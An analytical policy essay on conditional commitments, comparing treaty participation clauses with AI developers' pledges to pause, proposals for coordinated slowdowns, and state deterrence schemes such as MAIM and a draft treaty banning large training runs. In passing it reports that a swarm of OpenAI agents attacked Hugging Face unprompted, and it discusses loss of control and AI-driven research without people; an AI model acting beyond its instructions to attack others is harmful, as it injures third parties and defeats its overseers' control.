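An efficient outcome does not have to include everyone. If two fishing countries stop and the third continues, the outcome is efficient by this definition, because the third would lose by joining. Players in these games can revise their messages over many rounds, and they cannot break a promise. The experiments are therefore better suited to testing whether people can arrive at a good set of conditional promises than to testing whether they would keep them.

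Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment is better evidence of whether people keep promises, because its pledges were not binding. Nearly all players who knew the threshold for avoiding disaster gave what they had pledged. A treaty can set a known threshold by stating how many parties must join.

### Participation clauses in treaties

Under a minimum participation clause, a treaty binds nobody until enough parties have joined. Almost all international environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), but there is little evidence on how well the clauses promote cooperation. The clauses in the table differ a good deal in how much participation they require.

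| Treaty | Needed before it binds anyone | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | 11 ratifications, from parties with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Ratification by all 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet |
| Kyoto Protocol, on the climate | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
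| Paris Agreement, on the climate | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |

The Kyoto Protocol had only 22 parties in January 2000. In 2001 the United States, which had produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' emissions in 1990, announced that it would not ratify. The other industrialised countries had produced about 64%, including Russia's 17% or so, so the protocol could not reach the required 55% without Russia. Russia therefore had a veto, even though the rule looked like k-of-n. It ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect three months later.

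The Paris Agreement met its conditions for taking effect in less than a year. It was easier to join because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

The nuclear test ban treaty has a much stricter clause. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing to run it. The list covers states that had nuclear weapons or might have been able to build them. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, 179 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 are not among them. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

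Some of these states may be waiting for one another. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it withdrew its own ratification. An article published by the center predicts that China would probably ratify if the United States did. But even if the United States ratified, the treaty could not enter into force without North Korea. It requires 44 approvals, and if each independently had a 99% chance, the chance of getting them all would be only 64%.

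Countries have largely stopped testing nuclear weapons even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all the tests since the treaty opened for signature. States may have had other reasons to stop testing, so the treaty can't be credited with the whole decline. By the end of 2025, its monitoring network had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, but on-site inspections remain unavailable until the treaty takes effect. That could matter, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

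Participation clauses also differ from the fishing pledge in that they usually apply only at the start. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement does not lapse merely because departures bring membership below the number needed for it to enter into force. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and everyone else remained bound. If a party's promise depends on a particular rival's participation, the treaty needs a clause releasing that party when the rival leaves.

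### Broad treaties with weak duties

A treaty can meet its participation clause by requiring very little of the countries that join. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) thought this was largely what happened with the Kyoto Protocol. China, India and other developing countries joined because the protocol did not require them to cut emissions. Russia received a limit equal to its 1990 emissions, although by 2005 it was emitting 29% less than that. After the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify.

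Canada's target under the Kyoto Protocol required a real cut, to 6% below its 1990 emissions. By 2005 its emissions were 25% above the 1990 level, and it later left the protocol. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but a country could ask for a looser limit in that period as a condition of joining, so in effect the penalty worked only if the offending country agreed to it.

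Barrett predicted this trade-off between membership and effort in 1994, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. He expected environmental agreements to have either many members who promised little or a few who promised a lot. To see why, suppose the fishing countries agree to only half the original cut in their catch, and that this halves every payoff. If all three comply, each gets 1.5 instead of 3, but the gain from cheating also falls, from 1 to 0.5. If the harshest punishment they would carry out lowers a cheat's payoff by 0.6, it is enough to deter cheating under the weaker treaty but not under the stronger one.

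The weak treaty produces a total gain of 4.5. If two countries stop completely while the third continues, the total is 6, but the two that stop get only 1 each, so they would prefer the weak treaty. Barrett thought that a broad, shallow treaty could be the better choice when wider participation makes the effort cheaper, as it does with the climate. He objected to judging a treaty's success by the number of its members.

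Stronger conditional offers have not done much better. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other industrialised countries adopted it too, and dropped the idea when they refused. Before Kyoto it offered a 15% cut in emissions on similar terms, and settled for 8%. In 2007 the European Union promised a 20% cut whatever others did, and 30% if the United States and other industrialised countries matched it. A country that refused would still benefit from the 20% cut, so it had little reason to accept. The fishing pledge is a stronger inducement because a party that refuses gets nothing.

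The Montreal Protocol attracted wide participation even though its duties were demanding. It required both rich and poor countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned trade in them with countries outside the treaty, and, from 1990, paid developing countries for the cost of complying. Barrett argued that such trade sanctions can make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, because once enough countries have joined, the rest prefer to join too. In the fishing example, the refusal to buy fish had the same effect. India initially stayed out of the protocol and planned to produce more of the chemicals. It signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and the treaty offered it money, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

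The ozone problem was unusually favourable to joint action. Substitutes for the chemicals were cheap, and treaty members had their own reason to impose the trade ban, because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. Almost all traded goods cause some greenhouse gas emissions, so an equivalent climate ban would have to cover far more goods and would hurt the countries that imposed it. Outsiders might reasonably doubt that members would impose it.

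## What have AI developers promised to do if others do the same?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to slow down or stop if stated conditions hold, although they have nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban to keep them acting together. The best-known of these promises, called conditional pauses, come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they depend on three kinds of condition.

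A company may promise to stop if its own model can do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or if its rivals stop too. Its promise may also depend on a government, which could order everyone to stop or permit an agreement that would otherwise be illegal. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies might need clearance before jointly promising to delay new models.

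In these promises, the trigger event is a dangerous capability, and the approval conditions are the decisions of rivals and governments. An invasion is usually obvious to everyone, but the AI company itself normally runs the test for a dangerous capability, and it loses money if the test finds one.

### Promises that depend on what a model can do

Holden Karnofsky popularised the term "if-then commitment" in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer whose model reaches a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, its developer would first have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model.

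In its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company could choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them, and there was no penalty for getting this wrong.

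A company can keep an if-then commitment without anyone else's agreement. But if its rivals don't do the same, it may lose customers and staff to them without making the world much safer. Companies soon began to address this possibility in their policies.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The oldest promise about rivals is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race that left no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to succeeding first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter does not specify who would estimate that chance or decide which projects deserved help, and OpenAI has continued to compete with every other leading developer.

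Later clauses about rivals have mostly made it easier for developers to continue development. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, but OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

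Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, because a company's restraint achieves little if a less careful company releases the same capability. But when several companies have them, one that drops its safeguards gives the others grounds to do the same, though the clauses don't require it.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes commercial sense, because a company that is far ahead can wait without being overtaken. But if two companies are level, neither has to pause, even though both could stop together without either falling behind.

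| Promise | Condition | Action | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A worthy rival is close to succeeding | Stop competing and help the rival | Who judges the rival and its chances |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Its own model outgrows its safety measures | Pause training | Whether outsiders can check |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk passes a threshold the company chose | In the extreme, do not build or release | How high each company sets the threshold |
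| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its own requirements | How much loosening is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May not adopt its own in full | How many others, and how similar |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | It has a significant lead | Consider pausing | How long a lead is significant |

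In March 2026, protesters gathered outside AI companies' offices to demand that each company commit to stopping AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already informally agreed to something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest but had not committed to this in its new policy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

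This all-of rule requires approval from every party on a very long list, so the promise would probably never take effect. A company that thinks the condition will never be met can safely make the promise, so the promise is weak evidence of what the company would do if it were met.

### Two schemes for stopping together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a more detailed arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

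1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and prepare precautions.
5. Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor, or a law could require them to test and pause. The agreement and the shared auditor are the most likely to raise problems under competition law.

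Unlike the protesters' request, the scheme stops every developer when any one of them fails a test. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, there is a 41% chance that all five will have to pause. A developer with a good safety record might therefore be reluctant to join. But a developer that finds something dangerous has less reason to hide it, since its rivals will have to stop too. Before using the scheme, developers would have to agree which tests count, which work is "related" and what level of safety would allow work to resume.

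A May 2026 proposal would appeal directly to researchers at AI companies, rather than to the companies themselves. Researchers would first answer a survey about the circumstances in which they would stop work. They would then pledge to stop improving AI capabilities for some number of months if enough colleagues across the leading companies pledged the same. They could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company, with the companies' names hidden, so that signatories could see when the walkout was getting close.

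The proposal still leaves the number of months and the number of signatures blank. It also doesn't specify whether a single total would be enough or each company would need its own. If the total were 500 and 400 of the signatories worked for one company, the walkout would cripple that company and barely slow the others. Requiring enough signatures at each company would prevent this, but the most reluctant workforce could then block the walkout. The tentative list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, where researchers may risk more than their jobs.

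Researchers in the United States would take risks as well, since those on certain work visas have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs. The organisers would need to confirm that each signatory works at a leading company without exposing anyone, a problem the proposal does not fully solve. Letting people withdraw their pledges when their circumstances changed would be fair to them, but the total could then fall just before it reached the required number. According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would be informative, because it would undermine the argument that the industry can restrain itself.

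### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called on AI developers to set up a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. It warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious companies carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

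Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which he linked to a July public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for his new urgency: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Under the plan, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

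| Step in Amodei's plan | Whose agreement it needs | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Let independent evaluators work inside each company | Nobody else's | Anthropic and OpenAI committed to it |
| Set common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies | Rivals', and for some measures a government's | Rivals expressed support, and Amodei proposed a law |
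| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | Washington's and Beijing's, at least | The two agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents |

The other two steps depend heavily on the first, because rivals will find it hard to trust a promise they cannot check. The evaluators would have roughly an employee's access and examine both the finished models and how a company trains them. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators quite that much access in practice. He thinks full access is expensive and annoying even for well-meaning companies, because they have trade secrets to protect.

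Amodei admitted that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as arguing that companies should work together voluntarily on standards without waiting for that support.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and also promised to give evaluators access. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

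The rivals' support is hard to interpret. The second step partly depends on the government, and once the president had refused, an executive could endorse it with little risk of having to slow down. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence, because OpenAI could keep it without anyone's permission and people would notice if it did not. Trump did accept some voluntary measures. In late September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei later said recommended steps similar to his first. But Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow AI through regulation.

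On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A law would remove the need for rivals to trust one another, but Congress and probably the president would have to approve it.

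Amodei also announced two steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It would try a 14-day waiting period, and it had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore slowed down without the significant lead that its February policy had made a condition of pausing.

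Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic is still doing other research during the delay, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress. The 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research. Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but nobody has offered better ones, and they suggest that what a company does between training runs matters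 more than when a run starts.

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had announced a delay, whereas this proposal would limit capability, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was matching Anthropic or avoiding the question of a delay.

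### How many people would have to agree to stop a company?

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the judge would not have to defer to the government's experts. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

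The expiry date adds further approvals, because keeping a model stopped for six months would take three renewals. Even if each renewal had an independent 90% chance of being approved, an order the court had granted would last the full six months only 73% of the time. Most of the draft's rules make a stop harder to get or shorter, and training continues if the government does nothing, though a company might reasonably want protection against an official who stops its work for political reasons.

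In his November essay, Amodei wanted the government to have a well-defined process for blocking the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted states to remain free to regulate more strictly in most areas, whereas Wiblin complained that the draft would take away much of the states' power, including the power to halt a model.

### Stop first, or stop together?

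While companies were making these promises, people worried about AI were arguing over whether conditional promises were the right thing to ask for. Scott Alexander had long tried to distinguish mutual pauses from unilateral ones. In his Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps replying as though only America would stop.

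In the autumn of 2026, Alexander criticised people who wanted a unilateral stop. He called their position SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and defined it as the view that careful companies and countries should stop, and worried employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. In *Against SURA*, he argued that if careful people leave the race and it continues, careless people will win it. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he explained that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take safety most seriously.

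If neither happens in time, Alexander falls back on what he calls Plan C. As *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarises it, the careful companies race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they agree among themselves to pause, and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it just before the others catch up.

A joint pause can last longer than a lone one. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expected Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month, so a pause by Anthropic alone could last only a few weeks before a rival passed it. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies all stopped together, they might be able to pause for most of that time. This is a good argument for coordination, but Plan C depends heavily on an agreement that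 the companies would have to reach at the last moment, while each was tempted to go a little further.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves staff to safety work and existing products, and invites others to join. If nobody does, it resumes training.

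A company that stops gives its rival more reason to stop too if it will restart unless the rival joins. Suppose two companies compete for a year. Each month, both get 0 if they race and 3 if they stop. If only one stops, it gets −2 and the other gets 4. If the leader stops for the whole year whatever its rival does, the rival gets 48 by racing and at most 36 by stopping, so it races. If the leader will instead restart after two months unless the rival has stopped, the rival gets only 8 over the year by racing and 36 by stopping at once. The leader also gets 36 if the rival stops at once, and loses 4 if the rival keeps racing, so the attempt is worth making if the rival has more than a 10% chance of joining.

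As in the fishing example, the leader would give up even less by promising to stop only if its rival does. If such a promise had a 20% chance of producing a joint pause, stopping first would be the better choice only if it raised that chance above 28%. It might, because a company that has already stopped is hard to accuse of bluffing. But these calculations assume that the leader can restart from where it left off, that it would notice if its rival cheated, and that the rival would rather have a joint pause than a race. A rival that expects to win may prefer to race.

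Irving also disputed that a conditional promise must be easier to get from a company than an outright pause. A conditional promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which is more complicated than deciding to stop its own training run. He thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

Irving is right about the first decision, but the ambiguity comes back when the company has to decide whether to restart. If Anthropic had invited OpenAI to match its delay, it would have been unclear whether a proposal for flexible limits on superintelligence counted, or a six-week delay that set a rival back only three days. Irving's plan still handles doubt better in one respect, because at least one company has stopped training while the doubt is settled, whereas under a conditional promise everyone continues. But a company losing money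 every week will be inclined to decide that nobody has followed. Embedded evaluators could make that judgement instead, if the companies agreed beforehand what to look for.

Pace quotes Alexander defending his position with two analogies. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not want one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. He also would not ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil. Both analogies fit a company that shuts down for good, but Irving's proposal is more like a ceasefire with an end date, which Ukraine could offer without surrendering.

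Pace uses his own analogies to question a different assumption, that the careful company's AI would be much less dangerous than the careless company's. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. If the careful company's AI would be nearly as dangerous, helping that company win achieves little.

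Suppose the careless company has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, the careful one has a 20% chance, and a joint pause would reduce the risk to 10%. The careful company should then stop for good only if doing so has a better than 50% chance of bringing about the joint pause. If the careful company's risk is 29% instead, any chance above 5% is enough. Much of the quarrel between Alexander and his critics therefore seems to be about how much safer the careful companies are, which a test of game theory cannot settle.

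Buterin objected that Plan C amounts to a cruder plan for American dominance, in which "we are the good guys" and must get there first. He wanted rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, an idea he got partly from Alexander's older essays. Plan C does poorly by that standard because every company can believe that it is the careful one and has to stay ahead. Alexander could reply that he prefers two kinds of joint pause to Plan C, and that a rule can be good for everyone to follow without settling what to do when others break it.

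Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. Amodei had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they can't. Only the first reason would disappear if China joined a pause. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose a full pause, and if so, no promise by a rival would be enough to make Anthropic agree to one.

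Lifland would go further than Amodei or Irving. He thinks it will take many years to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is partly meant to convince China that the offer is serious. He would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

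Of the companies in this dispute, Anthropic has come closest to stopping first, with its six-week delay, but it has not invited the others to join, as Irving's plan requires. According to UA.News, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. That condition does not mention OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so neither can lengthen the pause by joining it.

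## Could states deter dangerous AI development with a jointly approved threat?

A company that pauses cannot make its rivals pause, but a state can threaten to disable a rival's AI project by force. Two proposals from 2025 each describe a system of such threats, meant to stop anyone from rushing to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work). In one, each state decides for itself when to attack, while in the other, a council led by the United States and China weighs the evidence.

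### Sabotage on one state's own judgement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called the arrangement without a council mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think that any state will sabotage a rival's project once it considers the risk unacceptable. A rival might use a superintelligence to dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all, so the others would have reason to act. They could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. Inspections and joint off-switches could later make the arrangement more stable.

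Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to act before a project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is practical for now because data centres for leading AI models are too large and give off too much heat for states to bury easily, and because most AI companies have poor security.

MAIM works like a k-of-n rule in which k is one. Suppose five states could each sabotage a sixth. Each has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous project and a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, and they judge independently.

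| Who must be convinced | Chance of action against a dangerous project | Chance of an attack on a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five states | 99.8% | 23% |
| Any two of five states | 97% | 2.3% |
| Both members of a two-state council | 49% | 0.25% |

If one state's suspicion is enough to trigger an attack, hardly any dangerous projects escape, but nearly a quarter of harmless ones are attacked. If there are only two states and both must agree, they attack few harmless projects but miss half the dangerous ones. Requiring agreement from any two of five states limits both kinds of mistake, though it works less well in practice because states that share intelligence are misled by the same errors.

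### How a complaint would move through the draft agreement

The proposal with a council comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat fewer than some leading models of 2025 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

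The treaty's Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and its "proactive" decisions require consensus. This is a cautious rule for approving training runs, since either country can block one, but it has the opposite effect on enforcement because either country can also block a response.

| Step | Time allowed | If the accused is the United States or China | If the accused is another party |
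|---|---|---|---|
| Another party gives notice of its concern | Accused must acknowledge within 36 hours | Cannot block it | Cannot block it |
| The accused explains itself | 5 days | Can give an empty answer, but the complaint can still go to the council | The same |
| The council approves an inspection | No deadline | Can veto it | Needs a friend on the council to veto it |
| Inspectors get access | 24 hours after the council calls for it | Can refuse, in breach of the agreement | The same |
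| The council finds a violation and recommends "Protective Actions" | No deadline | Can veto both | Needs a friend on the council to veto them |

We assume that finding a violation counts as a proactive decision. None of the articles on the council, inspections or disputes excludes an accused member from voting. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre, and the United States could veto one of an American data centre. Lord Derby similarly thought that an invader of Luxembourg could release the other guarantors. The accused state must also approve the inspection team. The agreement's technical body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to prevent endless objections, but a state could still argue about individuals until the 24 hours ran out.

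Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. In a council of two, nobody could vote when one member accused the other, so every such inspection would go ahead. The rule would work better with more members, because some would be neither accuser nor accused.

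The deadlines add up to six days if the accused uses all the time it has, five for the explanation and one for access. The 36 hours for acknowledging the complaint fall within the five days. The draft doesn't limit how long the council may deliberate or the inspectors may take, so the process would take at least six days if the accused delayed as much as it lawfully could. If the council took three days over the inspection and another three over its finding, and the inspectors took four, the recommendation would come on day 16. A party can also ask for an inspection without first seeking an explanation, which would save five days.

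### A state can skip the council

Article XII allows any party to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing facilities. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a state should first try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it does not need the council's recommendation.

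The council reviews each action afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting for its own security.

The council is therefore most useful when the accused is a third country. If the United States and China both recommend an attack on its data centre, neither has to fear that the other will retaliate. But if the accused is China, it can block the recommendation, and the United States has to decide alone whether to attack, as it would under MAIM. The draft would still improve on MAIM by setting an agreed limit on training and placing inspectors at known sites, so a state acting alone would have better evidence.

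The option of acting alone also makes the threat more credible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the council recommends action and an 80% chance that some state then acts. Without Article XII, the chance of a response is 40%. If there is also a 30% chance that a state acts when the council does not recommend it, the total rises to 55%. The drawback is that a state can also act alone on bad evidence.

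### What Washington would still have to approve

The council's recommendation would not oblige anyone to act, so each government would still need its own domestic approvals. In the United States, these depend on the kind of action. For a covert operation, the president must sign a written finding and notify Congress's intelligence committees, but does not need their consent.

It is less clear whether a president could order the bombing of a data centre without Congress's approval. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if their safety requires it, unless Congress agrees to the operation. Presidents have often ordered shorter operations without a vote. American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites without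 a vote in June 2025, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for Protective Actions. But under the executive branch's own test, even a limited strike on a major power such as China might need Congress's approval.

Ratifying the agreement would not give that approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, a treaty does not authorise the use of force unless Congress also passes a law specifically authorising it. Congress could pass that law when the Senate ratified the treaty, just as it authorised the defence of Formosa before any attack. If it waited for a crisis and took seven days to vote, the 16 days above would become 23. China's leaders would not need to win a comparable public vote, so they could not use a hostile legislature as an excuse for staying out. An American lobbying campaign could hardly turn China's legislature against intervention.

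### Finishing before the answer comes

A challenger that expects a slow response has a reason to hurry, and it learns from a formal complaint that somebody has noticed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips would pass the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours, before the challenger had to acknowledge the complaint. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the banned level, would take 160,000 chips about a week.

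The limit is deliberately low, so passing it would not in itself be a disaster. Inspectors stationed at large facilities might notice preparations. The main danger is a site the inspectors do not know about, or a government that expels them and starts training openly.

Estimates of how long the dangerous phase would last range from days to years. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM who co-wrote the draft, argued that once AI systems were doing AI research by themselves, this phase might last only days to weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections say months to years. A 23-day procedure would be useless in the first case and probably adequate in the second. Nobody has seen such a process from start to finish, so it would be unwise to design the procedure assuming there will be plenty of time.

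### Where to put the line

A limit based on computation is easy to state but goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a training run just under the limit could achieve what would now take nine times as much computation. They therefore want to ban much of the research that makes training more efficient, although this research would be harder to monitor than chips.

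The head of the agreement's technical body could change the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so either the United States or China could restore a limit that experts considered dangerous by blocking approval. Reversing the default, as the Security Council did for sanctions on Iran, would help by keeping a stricter limit in force until both countries agreed to relax it.

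MAIM's clearest red line is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. They don't think a threat needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the threshold. But a country blacked out by a cyberattack would know it, while a foreign government might not be able to tell from outside whether people were still directing a laboratory's research. This doubt is more dangerous when states may attack on their own judgement, because it can also lead them to attack a project that hasn't crossed the line.

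### Would losing the project be enough of a punishment?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation raised a difficulty that faster approval would not solve. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or its rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason not to try.

In the model used earlier, a threat deters when the chance of a response is above G/(G + L), where G is what the challenger gains if nobody responds and L is what it loses if somebody does. If sabotage only puts the challenger back where it would have been without the project, L is zero and even a 99% chance of sabotage does not deter it. If the challenger stands to gain 10 but would also lose an investment worth 2, the chance must be above 83%, which is hard to reach when the response needs approval from a council whose members may disagree.

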